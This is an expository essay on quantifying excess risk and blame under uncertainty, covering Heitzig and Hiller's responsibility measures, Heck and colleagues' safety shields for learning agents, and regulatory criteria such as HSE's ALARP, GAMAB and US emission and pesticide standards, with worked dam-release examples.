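The minimax measure fails the first condition for the same reason that the careless operators passed. Two people may each throw a stone at a window without seeing what the other does. The other person's stone might break the window anyway, so the worst-case risk is already 1 and throwing can't raise it, which means both throwers escape blame. Under the other two measures, each is fully to blame, because those measures use the scenario in which the other person doesn't throw.

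In a two-way election between an extremist and an acceptable candidate, a minority of the voters is never to blame under the minimax measure, because the rest could elect the extremist without them. But a single person who votes for the extremist is fully to blame under the risk-taking and negligence measures, because they risked casting the deciding vote.

The same example shows why all three measures can assign less responsibility to a larger group. Suppose there are 101 voters, and a group of 60 contains one supporter of the extremist and 59 opponents. The 59 opponents' votes make the extremist's defeat certain, so the group bears no blame. The one supporter couldn't count on their votes, so under the risk-taking and negligence measures he is fully to blame on his own. Under the minimax measure he is not to blame, but a group of 51 with one such supporter is, while the group of 60 isn't.

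The risk-taking and negligence measures can change when an assessor merges two decisions into one. In Heitzig and Hiller's example, a passer-by sees somebody having a heart attack, hesitates, and then walks on. If the assessor treats this as two decisions, it counts as two failures, which Heitzig and Hiller think may be right.

Under the minimax and negligence measures, an agent who wants to avoid responsibility can have a reason to stay ignorant. Suppose an agent has two options, and either might lead to disaster or to safety. Both look equally bad, so the choice seems to make no difference, and forward responsibility is 0. If the agent learns that one option is safe, forward responsibility rises to 1. The risk-taking measure gives 1 in both cases, because the choice always makes a difference in some scenario.

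Heitzig and Hiller also imply that the risk-taking measure fails the last condition in the table. The measure calculates forward responsibility as the agent's greatest influence on the risk in any scenario, rather than as the most blame the next choice could bring.

### "Tragic" verdicts

The main problem with the risk-taking measure is that some agents can't avoid blame. Heitzig and Hiller illustrate this with a simplified version of the climate problem as it looked around 1970. Humanity can heat the Earth or not, without knowing whether an ice age is coming. Heating prevents a catastrophe if an ice age is coming and causes one otherwise. Each choice leads to an avoidable catastrophe in one scenario, so ϱ is 1 for both, and humanity is fully to blame whatever it does, even if it guesses right. Heitzig and Hiller call such verdicts "tragic". The two gates have the same structure, with 0.6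 in place of 1.

The negligence measure avoids these verdicts by subtracting the blame that nobody could have avoided. Both climate choices then score 1 − 1 = 0, and both gates score 0.6 − 0.6 = 0. In return, it gives up the condition that somebody is to blame for an avoidable harm. If humanity guesses wrong, there is a catastrophe that the other choice would have prevented, and nobody is responsible for it. (As Heitzig and Hiller word this condition, it covers only cases without uncertainty, so their climate example doesn't strictly break it, but it does show the kind of gap they are worried about.)

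In the later paper *Quantifying Responsibility with Probabilistic Causation*, Hiller and Heitzig (2021) write that they see no reasonable way to avoid both gaps in responsibility and unavoidable blame, so one has to choose which to avoid. They also change the forward part of the negligence measure so that it depends on whether the agent has one strategy whose risk is high in every scenario and another whose risk is low in every scenario. It equals the lowest risk of the first minus the highest risk of the second, or 0 if that is negative. For the gates it is 0, because the operators can't reliably raise or lower the risk.

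It seems right for a safety standard to allow gaps. A test that everybody fails can't help the operators at the gates, who have done nothing wrong by opening one. But the negligence measure has two defects that a standard would need to fix.

One problem is that a careless policy can have a negligence of 0 when a gamble is unavoidable. Suppose the operators could also open the left gate without warning people downstream, with a risk of 0.2 if the gate is sound and 0.6 if it is cracked. This is never safer than opening the left gate properly, and in one scenario it is much more dangerous. But its largest excess is also 0.6, so its negligence is 0, even though Heitzig and Hiller expect their measure to treat any dominated choice as negligent. The same problem arises in their own analysis of elections with three or more candidates. A lone voter takes a risk of 1 however she votes, since even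 a vote for one acceptable candidate might keep another from beating the extremist. Her negligence is therefore 0 even if she votes for the extremist.

A separate rule can fix this. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) reports a consensus among decision theorists that decisions should respect dominance. A standard could therefore fail any policy if another policy is at least as safe in every scenario and safer by more than ε in at least one. The operators who gave no warning would then fail. So would the careless operators in the earthquake example, whichever excess the standard uses. If the list of policies is finite, at least one of the policies that minimize the largest excess will always pass the rule.

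The other defect appears when the operators can send down the diver, because those who inspect then get more blame than those who guess. Heitzig and Hiller apply their formula to each choice in turn. Sending the diver raises V(s) from 0 to 0.01, so the operators who do it have a negligence of 0.01. Declining leaves V(s) at 0, because the operators could still happen to open the sound gate. They then face two equally bad gambles, and their negligence is 0 whichever gate they open.

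Comparing complete policies solves this problem. "Inspect, then open the sound gate" has a largest excess of 0.01, while opening either gate blindly has a largest excess of 0.6. Subtracting the minimum of 0.01 correctly gives 0 for inspecting and 0.59 for guessing. The minimax measure gives the right result even when applied to one choice at a time. In the climate example, if humanity could have studied the problem first, the measure assigns full blame to a decision to guess, whether or not the guess is lucky.

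### Which form to choose

If an opponent can see the policy and choose the scenario in response, the regulator should use the excess of the worst case. Against a saboteur who always finds the weakest point, a policy's real risk R is its worst-scenario risk, and the lowest achievable risk V is the smallest worst-scenario risk of any policy, so the difference is the ordinary excess R − V. If the earthquake were an attacker certain to destroy the dam, the careless operators really would add nothing to the risk.

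Earthquakes and hidden cracks don't depend on which policy is chosen, so the largest excess is the better default for circumstances like these. If a policy passes, no other policy would have lowered the risk by more than ε in any scenario on the list. Before adopting this standard, the regulator should calculate how small the largest excess can be made, including by policies that inspect, wait or randomise. If that minimum is above ε, no policy can pass.

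In that case she shouldn't simply raise ε, because the tolerance of 0.6 needed for the gates would be absurd anywhere else. She should subtract the smallest achievable value of the largest excess, as the negligence measure does, but calculate it over complete policies and add the dominance rule. She should also publish the number she subtracted, along with V. The residents below the gates could then see that the choice may have added 0.6 to their risk, and that it would be worth paying for a way to find the crack.

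Often the regulator knows something about the probabilities, even if she can't give exact ones. Manski describes rules that use upper and lower bounds, and Anderson and Zachary recommend a similar compromise, with a few core scenarios and limits on the probabilities of more extreme ones. Suppose engineers are confident that the probability of the crack being in the left gate is between 0.1 and 0.3. Opening the left gate then has an average excess of at most 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18, while for the right gate it could be as high as 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. Even 0.18 is far above any sensible tolerance, but the operators now know to open the left gate.

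## Adding up the excess over a series of decisions

Operators choose policies repeatedly. Suppose they make 100 decisions in a row, each time choosing an option with a 0.001 chance of a deadly flood when they could have chosen one with no risk. Every decision passes the difference test with ε = 0.001. But the chance of getting through all 100 without a flood is 0.999^100, or about 0.905, so the total risk is about 0.095. The lowest achievable risk for the whole series was 0, so the total excess is about 95 times the tolerance.

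One remedy is to set a smaller limit for each decision. Maeda, Watahiki and colleagues (2019), in *Reconnaissance and Planning algorithm for constrained MDP*, derive such a limit for automated agents. They score each action by the chance of an accident if the agent takes it and then follows a fixed baseline policy, ideally the safest one. If the baseline is safe enough to begin with, an agent can keep its total risk over T decisions to at most c by taking only actions that score c/T or less. For 100 decisions and a total risk of 0.001, the limit is 0.00001 per decision. If the agent departs from the baseline in only 10 of the 100 decisions, the limit can be about nine times as high.

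This limit covers the whole risk that follows an action, including the part nobody could avoid. At Site A, where the safest policy has a risk of 0.004, no action could have a risk as low as 0.00001, even if the operators added none.

The limit also falls to zero as T grows. Maeda and colleagues say this is expected because any accident with a positive probability will eventually happen. That is true only if the probability doesn't shrink too fast. The agent with the endless list of ever safer actions kept its total risk arbitrarily low by halving the risk at each step. An endless series of decisions can therefore stay within one risk budget, but the budget can't be divided equally among them.

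### A baseline that moves

A limit per decision can also miss how one decision raises the lowest achievable risk for all later ones. At Site C, turning down the repair raised V from 0.004 to 0.30. An assessor who recalculates V before each later decision will find zero excess whenever the operators choose the safest policy still available, even though the dam has a 30% chance of a deadly flood.

She needs to separate the increases in the lowest achievable risk that the operators caused from those they didn't. If she measured everything against the original 0.004, she would also blame the operators for bad luck, such as a storm that raised it.

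### The summation identity

Let h be a history, meaning everything that the agent has done and everything that has happened so far. V(h) is the lowest risk the agent can still achieve from that point, and R(h) is its risk if it continues with its own policy. Once the harm event has happened, both are 1. The step excess at h is

e(h) = (average of V after the agent's next choice) − V(h)

The average is over the chance events that follow the choice. The step excess is never negative, because no choice can bring the average below V(h).

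R(h) is likewise the average of R after the next choice. Subtracting V(h) from both sides, then adding and subtracting the average of V, gives

R(h) − V(h) = e(h) + average of (R − V) after the next choice

The same equation applies to the R − V on the right, and so on until the series ends. At that point the harm event either has or hasn't happened, so R and V are equal and nothing remains. The result is

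R − V = sum over all histories h of P(h) × e(h)

Here R and V are the values at the start, and P(h) is the probability that the agent's policy leads to h. The total risk minus the starting minimum is therefore the sum of the step excesses, each weighted by the probability of reaching that step.

In the series of 100 decisions, the operators reach decision k without a flood with probability 0.999^(k−1). Weighting each decision's excess of 0.001 by this probability gives a total of 0.095, slightly below the unweighted 100 × 0.001. At Site C, refusing the repair contributes 0.296 and partial release this season adds 0.0005. The total is 0.2965, the same as when the two decisions are treated as a single policy.

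The weights matter more when chance decides which choices the agent will face. Suppose the operators at Site A decide how much water to release in June and again in August, with a 10% chance of a storm in between. If they release enough in June, the lowest achievable risk in August is 0.04 after a storm and 0 otherwise, so V is 0.004 at the start. But they release less in June, which raises the lowest achievable risk after a storm to 0.05. The weighted average is now 0.005, so June's step excess is 0.001.

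The storm comes, and in August the operators choose a policy with a risk of 0.08 when 0.05 was possible. The excess for that step is 0.03, but they had only a 10% chance of facing this decision, so it contributes 0.003. The total excess is 0.004. This agrees with a direct calculation, because their risk at the start was 0.1 × 0.08 = 0.008. The storm raised the lowest achievable risk from 0.005 to 0.05, and that increase is rightly not counted in the operators' excess.

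### Incurred risk

To calculate the total excess, an assessor has to know what the agent would have done in every situation, including the August without a storm. A shield usually has information only about what actually happens. Heck and colleagues therefore define *incurred risk*, which is the same weighted sum over only the steps on the path the agent has followed. Because no term in the sum is negative, the incurred risk never exceeds the total excess.

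In the example, the agent passes through three stages. In each of the first two, it can take a safe action or a risky one with a 0.1 chance of disaster. The third stage has an unavoidable 0.1 chance of disaster, so the lowest achievable risk is 0.1. The safety threshold is 0.2, which leaves 0.1 for excess risk.

Suppose the agent tosses a coin to choose its first action. After the safe action, the lowest achievable total risk is 0.1. After the risky one, it rises to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19. The average is 0.145, so the incurred risk is 0.145 − 0.1 = 0.045, which is within the budget.

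This measure checks each path separately, so it can miss a policy's total excess. Suppose the agent in the example always takes the risky action in the second stage, where the step excess is 0.09. If the coin chose the risky action first and the agent survived, that path has a probability of 0.45, so the incurred risk rises by 0.0405 to 0.0855. If the coin chose the safe action, the path has a probability of 0.5, so the incurred risk rises by 0.045 to 0.09. Both totals are within the budget, but the policy includes both paths, so its total excess is 0.045 + 0.0405 + 0.045 = 0.1305. Its total risk is 0.2305, which exceeds the threshold.

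### Why no shield can do everything

Heck and colleagues prove that no formula can solve the problem completely. An ideal shield would make every policy safe, meaning that its total risk stays within the threshold, and would never interfere with a policy that was already safe. For any threshold strictly between 0 and 1, there is a situation in which no shield can do both.

The proof needs only a risk threshold of 0.5 and five states: a fork, a left room, a right room, disaster and safety. The agent moves from the fork to the left or right room with equal probability. Each room has a harmless action and an action that is certain to cause disaster. An agent that would take the dangerous action in only one room, whether left or right, has a total risk of 0.5, so it counts as safe. An agent that would take it in both rooms has a risk of 1, which is above the threshold.

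Suppose an agent arrives on the left and proposes the dangerous action. The shield has no information about what the agent would have done on the right. If the shield blocks the action, it interferes with the safe agent that proposes the dangerous action only on the left, because that agent has the same history and makes the same proposal. If the shield allows the action, it has to block the dangerous action on the right, or the agent that proposes it on both sides will never be blocked. But then it interferes with the safe agent that proposes the dangerous action only on the right.

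For other thresholds, Heck and colleagues put another chance event before the fork. With a threshold of 0.2, for example, this event could cause disaster at once with probability 0.1, lead to the fork with probability 0.2, and otherwise lead to safety. The total risk is then at most 0.2 exactly when the risk at the fork is at most 0.5, so the same argument applies.

The conflict disappears at a threshold of zero because there is no allowed risk to divide between the two rooms. An agent that is dangerous only on the left has a risk of 0.5, which is now too high whatever it would do on the right. The shield can therefore block the dangerous action in both rooms without interfering with any safe policy. By the summation identity, the same is true whenever the threshold equals V. A policy then meets the threshold only if its step excess is zero at every step it might reach, which a shield can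 check one step at a time.

The theorem applies to a shield that receives one proposed choice at a time. A regulator who can make the operators submit a complete policy before the season starts can avoid the conflict by calculating the policy's total risk, but she then has to make sure they follow it.

### Three compromises

Heck and colleagues propose three kinds of shield that meet only part of the ideal. When any of them blocks a choice, it makes the agent take one of the safest actions instead.

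| Shield | Assumption about unseen paths | Is every shielded policy safe? | What it leaves alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | the agent would be as safe as possible | no | every safe policy |
| Pessimistic | the agent would be as dangerous as possible | yes | choices that fit no unsafe policy |
| Saturated | the agent is bound by limits set in advance | yes | as much as it can without becoming unsafe |

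The optimistic shield allows any choice that keeps the incurred risk within the budget. It guarantees only that the agent's choices on each path, taken alone, would fit some safe policy, so it allows the policy with a total risk of 0.2305.

The pessimistic shield instead measures how much safer the agent has been than the most dangerous policy. In the three-stage example, that policy has a risk of 0.271, so to meet the threshold of 0.2 the agent has to gain a margin of 0.071 before the shield allows any risky choice. Tossing the coin gains only 0.0405, so the shield blocks it. An agent that is certain to take the safe action first gains 0.081. It can then take any action, because the worst remaining risk is 0.19.

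A saturated shield is safe, but allowing any further policy would make it unsafe. At the fork, one saturated shield allows the dangerous action only on the left, and another only on the right. Others divide the allowed risk between the two sides, permitting the action with probability up to p on the left and up to 1 − p on the right. Somebody has to choose among these shields, and the theorem provides no basis for the choice.

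Heck and colleagues prove that saturated shields exist but have no general method for calculating one, so they approach one gradually. They start with a shield that allows only the safest actions, then go through a log of the agent's choices and permit each one if the worst policy then allowed would still meet the threshold. The order matters because permitting a useless risky choice early in the log can leave too little allowable risk for a valuable one later.

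They do this either offline, from an existing log, or online, updating the shield after each episode. The online shield can't safely update during an episode. If it did, then whichever way the agent went at the fork, the shield would approve the dangerous action because nothing had yet used the budget on the other branch, and the total risk would be 1. This is the moving baseline again, since each approval looks harmless when judged from the agent's current position.

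### How the shields performed

The next table shows results for the greedy agent with a threshold of 20% in three of the four environments Heck and colleagues used to test the δ-shields. Each cell gives the risk, followed by the share of the agent's choices that the shield allowed.

| Environment | No shield | Optimistic | Pessimistic | Offline | Online |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 12.5% | 12.5%, 100% | 0%, 2% | 12.5%, 97% | 12.5%, 94% |
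| Smaller drone grid | 24.0% | 24.2%, 100% | 0%, 21% | 20.0%, 66% | 16.0%, 54% |
| Larger drone grid | 91.2% | 58.6%, 97% | 0%, 16% | 20.0%, 74% | 19.7%, 73% |

With the optimistic shield, risk exceeded the threshold in about half of the 36 combinations of environment, agent and threshold. In the corridor, an agent that acted at random had a 73% risk with or without the shield. This is probably because the shield weights each action's risk by the probability of the path leading to it. After ten coin tosses, any particular path has a probability of about one in a thousand, so even an action that is certain to cause disaster adds at most 0.001 to the incurred risk, and the agent can keep acting recklessly while using little of its risk budget.

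The pessimistic shield was safe but allowed essentially the same choices as a classical shield. The offline and online shields were much more useful. On the larger drone grid, they reduced the risk from 91% to the threshold while still allowing nearly three-quarters of the agent's choices. Their guarantee depends on knowing the true probabilities in the environment, which are easy to get in a simulation but would be hard to determine at a dam.

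The offline shields also need a lot of data. Each learned from a million steps, although most were close to their final performance after 40,000. For the random agent on the smaller drone grid, the offline shield still allowed no more than the classical one.

Keeping track of history usually helped. On the larger drone grid, a version of the offline shield that ignores history allowed only 16% of the greedy agent's choices, compared with 74% for the full version. A shield that doesn't track how much risk the agent has already taken has to set its limits to allow for the possibility that the agent may have taken the maximum permitted.

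### Two lapses in a row

Adding up excess also raises a question about blame, since an agent may fail twice to prevent the same harm. Heitzig and Hiller discuss two such cases. In one, an agent can rescue a stranger now or hesitate, and may get a second chance after hesitating.

Suppose the chance of a second opportunity is 90%. Hesitating raises the lowest achievable risk of death from 0 to 0.1, so its step excess is 0.1. If the second opportunity comes and the agent walks away, the risk rises from 0 to 1, a step excess of 1. Weighted by the 0.9 probability that the second opportunity comes, this contributes 0.9. The two lapses add up to 1, the total risk of a policy of never helping, so counting both lapses doesn't count the death twice.

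Heitzig and Hiller instead add the blame for each choice the agent actually made, without weights, so this agent would score 1.1. A score above 1 can't be a probability, but it may still be a reasonable measure of bad conduct. They accept such scores elsewhere, as in a two-round committee vote where a lone voter who supports a harmful proposal both times can score 2 under their risk-taking and negligence measures.

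If the agent hesitates but then rescues the stranger, nobody dies, and some accounts of responsibility would assign no blame. Heitzig and Hiller point out that the agent still risked the stranger's life. A safety standard should also count that risk and keep the charge of 0.1. Otherwise, every gamble that turned out well would restore the budget for the next one.

In the other case, the former lifeguard passes a person having a heart attack, and nobody can say how likely a delayed rescue is to work. The assessor has two scenarios, one in which any delay is fatal and one in which delay does no harm. Under the risk-taking and negligence measures, hesitating scores 1 because of the first scenario, and then walking on scores 1 because of the second. The total is 2, although the two lapses together add only 1 to the risk in either scenario. To find the largest excess of the whole policy, an assessor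 should therefore add up the excess from each step within each scenario, and then take the larger total.

The minimax measure gives a total of 1, but assigns all of the blame to the hesitation. After that, the worst case is already certain death, so walking on adds nothing to the total. This is a bad incentive, because helping at that point might still save the person's life.

The largest excess of the whole policy has a similar weakness. It is 1 both for a lifeguard who hesitates and then helps and for one who hesitates and walks on. The number of lapses we count should therefore depend on our purpose. To limit the probability of harm, we should count the death once, but to review the lifeguard's conduct, we should judge each decision by what was still possible at the time.

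### Keeping the account

A workable standard begins with a fixed period, such as a ten-year licence. At the start, the regulator calculates V for the whole period and sets one tolerance, ε, for the total excess from all the decisions in it. At each decision, she adds the operators' step excess to the total. She doesn't add to the total because of a storm or subtract from it because the operators were lucky.

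If she has the complete policy, she can weight each step's excess by the step's probability. But weights alone would let the operators plan to do nothing in a storm that has a one-in-a-thousand chance of coming, because the weighted excess could be at most 0.001. This holds even if doing nothing in the storm would make a deadly flood certain and opening the spillway would prevent it. Once the storm came, the residents would face an excess of 1, so a standard that uses weights should also limit each step's excess before weighting.

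If she can see only what happens, she should leave out the weights and count each step excess in full. The weighted sum is the average of these totals over all the paths the policy might take, so if no path's total can exceed ε, the average can't either. The rule is therefore safe, although the theorem means that it must sometimes block a safe policy. At the fork, with a budget of 0.5, it allows the dangerous action with probability up to 0.5 on each side, which is one of the saturated shields. In the three-stage example, the coin toss uses 0.045 of the budget of 0.1, leaving 0.055. The risky action in the second stage would add 0.09, so the agent can't take it with certainty, but it could take it with probability up to about 0.61.

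Once the operators have used the whole budget, they have to take the safest option at every later decision, and each further lapse is a new breach. They can't argue, as the lifeguard could under the minimax measure, that the damage is already done.

At Site A, partial release exceeds the lowest achievable risk by slightly less than 0.0005 a season. With ε = 0.001 for the ten-year licence, the operators can use partial release in two seasons and must choose full release in the other eight. They would probably save partial release for the driest summers. This is better than dividing ε equally across the ten years, because 0.0001 a year would never be enough for partial release.

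The account may need updating when circumstances change in ways the original calculation didn't include. If engineers in the fourth year invent a cheap way to strengthen the dam, the regulator should recalculate the lowest achievable risk from that date but keep the earlier charges. If the operators sell the dam, the new owner isn't to blame for the operators' decisions but should inherit only what is left of the budget. Otherwise, two companies could sell the dam back and forth every two years and use partial release forever.

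## Setting the standard beside an acceptable-risk threshold

The account limits the risk that the operators add, but not the total risk to residents. Even if the operators at Site C chose full release every season for ten years, adding nothing to the account, the town would still have about a 97% chance of at least one deadly flood.

Suppose the regulator therefore also sets an acceptable-risk threshold, τ, of 0.01 per season. For simplicity, the tolerance ε = 0.001 again applies to a single season. The nine policies at the three dams then divide as follows:

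| | Excess at most 0.001 | Excess above 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk at most 0.01 | Site A: full, partial. Site B: full, partial, hold | none |
| Risk above 0.01 | Site C: full, partial | Site A: hold. Site C: hold |

Full and partial release at Site C pass only the difference test. The operators there have done nearly everything they can, but the residents face at least 30 times the risk that the threshold allows. The residents should complain to whoever can give the operators better options, for example by rebuilding the dam.

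No policy in this example passes only the threshold test, but a different example could include one. Suppose the operators at Site B could also raise the water above its usual level, at a risk of 0.005. This would easily meet the threshold, but the town would face a deadly flood about once in 200 seasons, compared with none under full release. Whether that is wrong depends partly on the value of the extra water, which is not part of either test.

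The same dam can't produce both kinds of mismatch. The difference test allows any risk up to V + ε. If that limit is below τ, every policy that passes the difference test also meets the threshold. If it is above τ, every policy that meets the threshold also passes the difference test. With these numbers, the two limits are equal when V = 0.009, so the tests agree on every policy for a dam with that V.

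A regulator with only one dam could therefore use either test and get the same verdicts by setting τ = V + ε, which is 0.005 at Site A. But V varies along the river, so no single threshold matches the difference test at every site. The tests can also disagree at Site A if V changes. If a cheap repair lowers V there to 0.001, the difference test allows a risk of only 0.002, but the threshold still allows 0.005.

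### The case for a fixed limit

The best argument for a threshold is that it protects the person exposed to the risk, whatever the operators could have done. A resident below Site C faces the same danger even if the operators had no better option. Under a purely relative standard, her protection depends on a list of policies that she didn't write and can't change.

Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, recognises this argument. Its *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) describes an "equity-based" criterion, which starts from the premise that everybody has an unconditional right to a certain level of protection. In practice, this usually means a maximum risk for any individual. If the risk cannot be reduced below that maximum, it is unacceptable however large the benefits.

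A threshold can also forbid an activity altogether. The difference test can't do this unless stopping counts as an available policy, because some policy on the list always passes. In 1967, British regulations banned the manufacture and use of 2-naphthylamine, a potent carcinogen. It turns directly from a solid into a vapour, which made workers' exposure very hard to control. A manufacturer with the best controls in the industry could still have given its workers cancer, even though it would have had no excess risk compared with other ways of making the chemical.

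Thresholds depend more on what is achievable than this argument suggests. HSE's upper limit for workers is a 1 in 1,000 chance of death a year. Lewis (2007) writes in *Risk Criteria* that HSE first used that figure because it was close to the risk that high-risk groups already faced in mining, quarrying, demolition and deep-sea fishing. HSE writes that its limits come from the activities that are hardest to control, and that the limits "rarely bite". *Risk Assessment*, a set of university slides by Haugen and Rausand, includes "Criterion must be possible to meet!" in its advice on setting limits.

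People who set thresholds therefore do consider V, or something like it, but only once, before they fix τ. An operator can later raise V by removing an inconvenient policy from the list, but doing so doesn't change τ.

Regulators sometimes set different thresholds because safety is cheaper in one case than another. HSE's upper limit for members of the public who have a risk imposed on them is 1 in 10,000 a year. But for new houses near a chemical plant, HSE generally advises against any significant development where a resident's risk would exceed 1 in 100,000 a year. Refusing permission for houses that don't exist yet costs relatively little, while making an existing neighbourhood safer can be very expensive, so the limit for future residents is ten times stricter. This difference is hard to justify if the limit represents an unconditional right, but it makes sense if the limit also reflects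 what the regulator can achieve.

### Criteria that regulators use

HSE divides risks into three regions. The highest is unacceptable, and HSE rules out any activity there unless the risk can be reduced or there are exceptional reasons to keep the activity. The middle region is tolerable, meaning that people put up with the risks for some benefit, provided the risks are "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). The lowest region is broadly acceptable, and its upper limit is a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of death a year for both workers and the public.

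These figures describe the risk to one person, whereas the harm event at the dams is a flood that kills at least one person. To compare them, suppose each town has 3,000 residents, a deadly flood kills five of them on average, and there is one flood season a year. An average resident's risk under full release at Site C is 0.3 × 5/3,000, or 1 in 2,000 a year, which is five times HSE's limit for the public. Under full release at Site A, it is 1 in 150,000, which is tolerable if it is ALARP. The regulator's threshold of 0.01 corresponds to 1 in 60,000. People who live just below the dam face a higher risk than the average resident, so a limit on individual risk should be checked against their risk, not the average.

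HSE has a separate limit for large accidents. An accident that kills 50 or more people at a major industrial site is intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. HSE based this limit on installations at Canvey Island, on the Thames, where ministers had decided that the risk was just tolerable after improvements. HSE says the limit may not be valid for very different risks, such as a dam bursting.

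Even in the lowest, "broadly acceptable" region, operators have to reduce risk wherever it is reasonably practicable. In the late 1990s, the average risk of dying from a gas fire, explosion or carbon monoxide poisoning in Great Britain was about 1 in 1.5 million a year, below HSE's upper limit for that region. HSE nevertheless took firm enforcement action, because some landlords were putting their tenants in danger to save the cost of simple safety checks.

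The framework therefore combines an absolute limit at the top with a relative duty below it. HSE has since archived the 2001 document. As of June 2025, it was reviewing its ALARP guidelines but said it didn't intend to change the framework's principles.

France uses a more purely relative rule for trains, trams and similar systems, called GAMAB, from the French for "globally at least as good". Haugen and Rausand explain that a new system's overall risk must be no higher than that of any equivalent existing system. "Globally" means that the new system can be worse in one respect, such as collisions, if it is sufficiently better in another, such as fires. The comparator is the existing system, and the tolerance is zero. If regulators measure the risks accurately, this baseline can move only towards safety, unlike the baseline of the two firms, which rose because each matched the other's risk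 and added a little. But a new tram can pass by matching an old one that was needlessly dangerous.

Germany's rule for transport, *minimum endogenous mortality*, starts from the rate at which people die from technology, including work, machines, transport and sport. In developed countries, this rate is lowest among children aged 5 to 15, at about 2 in 10,000 a year. The "minimum" in the rule's name is this lowest rate of any age group, not V, the lowest risk of any policy. A new transport system may add at most 1 in 100,000 a year to that rate. Since both numbers are fixed, the rule is an absolute limit of 1 in 100,000 a year on the new system's own risk, and the limit stays the same even if the builders could easily have made the system safer.

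The American "lowest achievable emission rate" is closer to V. It applies to new or modified sources of pollution in areas that fail to meet national air quality standards. The U.S. Code (2013) defines it as the stricter of two limits: the strictest in any state's plan for that class of source, unless the owner shows that it isn't achievable, and the strictest that any source of that class has achieved in practice. The law also forbids a source to exceed the separate federal standard for new sources, so the rule is relative but has an absolute cap.

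Using the best existing plant as the comparator is practical because the regulator can look up its emissions instead of calculating the minimum over every conceivable design. However, the rule can miss a cleaner design that nobody has built or planned. It also limits emissions rather than harm, so a factory could match the cleanest plant in the country and still endanger people who live unusually close.

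A related American rule for hazardous air pollutants treats old and new sources differently. According to a court opinion published by FindLaw, a new source must do at least as well as the best-controlled similar source, while existing sources must generally match the average of the best-performing 12%. Regulators set these minimum requirements without considering cost. The separate standards are one way to account for the owner of an old plant having fewer options than someone who hasn't built yet.

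American pesticide law uses "negligible" in an absolute sense. Before 1996, the law seemed to ban residues of cancer-causing pesticides in processed food but allowed them in raw produce. The Food Quality Protection Act of 1996 set a single standard for both. The U.S. Code now defines a residue limit (which it calls a "tolerance", unrelated to ε) as "safe" if there is a reasonable certainty that no harm will result from people's total exposure to the chemical. The definition contains no number, but Turner (2011) describes the standard as allowing a cancer risk of no more than one in a million, and Watnick describes it as requiring that the risk be negligible.

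This standard doesn't subtract the lowest achievable risk, so a residue with a risk of one in two million passes even if farmers could control the pest equally well without the chemical, and one with a risk of one in a hundred thousand fails even if nothing else works. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pesticide Legislation*, other food additives remain subject to the "zero-risk" Delaney clause. This absolute rule is stricter still, since it amounts to setting τ at 0 for cancer.

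Two thresholds with the same number can allow different levels of risk if they cover different periods. HSE's one in a million is a risk per year, while American regulators usually calculate cancer risk over a lifetime. Over 70 years, HSE's figure adds up to about 70 in a million.

| Criterion | What it requires | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| HSE's three regions | individual risk below a fixed limit, and ALARP | mixed |
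| GAMAB | overall risk no worse than that of existing systems | relative |
| Minimum endogenous mortality | at most 1 in 100,000 a year from a new system | absolute |
| Lowest achievable emission rate | emissions as low as the best similar source, within a federal cap | relative, with an absolute cap |
| US pesticide standard | cancer risk of at most one in a million | absolute |

AI has no agreed numerical limit like these. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* recommends that companies set risk thresholds but use them mainly to choose capability thresholds, the levels of model capability at which stronger safeguards apply, because risk estimates are still unreliable. Companies that sign the European Union's voluntary *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) must define measurable tiers for each systemic risk, normally based on a model's capabilities, and explain how they will decide whether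 the risk is acceptable. They must allow a safety margin, and may develop or release a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. This is a threshold test in which each company chooses its own τ. Several companies' frameworks also contain clauses that compare a model with competitors' models.

### What ALARP adds

The difference test doesn't take cost into account. Suppose that moving from partial to full release at Site A would cost the farmers £2 million in lost water and lower the risk from 0.0045 to 0.0040, a reduction of 0.0005. That works out at £2 million/0.0005, or £4 billion for each deadly flood averted. Partial release is within ε, so the test doesn't require full release, but it wouldn't require it even if the move cost only £20. If ε were 0.0001, the test would require full release at either cost.

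ALARP compares a risk with the money, time or trouble needed to avert it. The definition of "reasonably practicable" comes from a 1949 case, *Edwards v. National Coal Board*, about whether a mine's owner should have made the roof and sides of an underground road secure. As HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* explains, the term is narrower than "physically possible". The owner can refuse a safety measure only by showing that the sacrifice would be grossly disproportionate to the risk.

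The scales are therefore tilted towards safety, and a measure can be reasonably practicable even if it costs more than its benefits are worth. HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* puts this as a ratio. With k as the disproportion factor, a measure is reasonably practicable if

cost ÷ (reduction in risk × value of averting the harm) ≤ k

HSE has no formula for k, but it gives rules of thumb that began with its submission to a 1987 inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station: up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones.

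HSE's *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'* puts the cost to society of a fatal injury at £2,264,000 in 2025 prices. If a deadly flood kills five people on average, averting one is worth £11.32 million, ignoring damage to property. Moving from partial to full release therefore has an expected benefit of 0.0005 × £11.32 million, or £5,660. It costs about 353 times that, so partial release is ALARP.

This result depends on how many people a flood would kill, which the harm event "at least one death" leaves out. With k = 10, the operators would have to choose full release if deadly floods killed an average of 177 people or more. Anyone adding cost to a standard therefore needs an estimate of severity as well as R and V.

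Holding the water at Site A is a harder case. Suppose that partial release costs £500,000 more than holding and, as before, full release costs another £2 million. With k = 10, the operators could try to justify holding by comparing it only with the safest policy. Full release would cost them £2.5 million more than holding and remove a risk of 0.016, a benefit worth about £181,000. The cost is 13.8 times the benefit, which is more than k, so they don't have to adopt full release.

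But partial release would remove nearly all of the same risk, 0.0155, for a fifth of the money. Its ratio is about 2.8, so they do have to adopt it. The difference test needs only V, but to apply ALARP properly an assessor has to compare a policy with every safer one, because the safest may be too expensive while a slightly less safe one is well worth its cost.

The choice of k matters here too. With k = 2, HSE's figure for low risks to the public, the operators could keep holding the water. A resident's average risk would then be about 1 in 30,000 a year, which is in the middle of the tolerable region, and HSE's rules of thumb don't settle whether a risk of that size is high or low.

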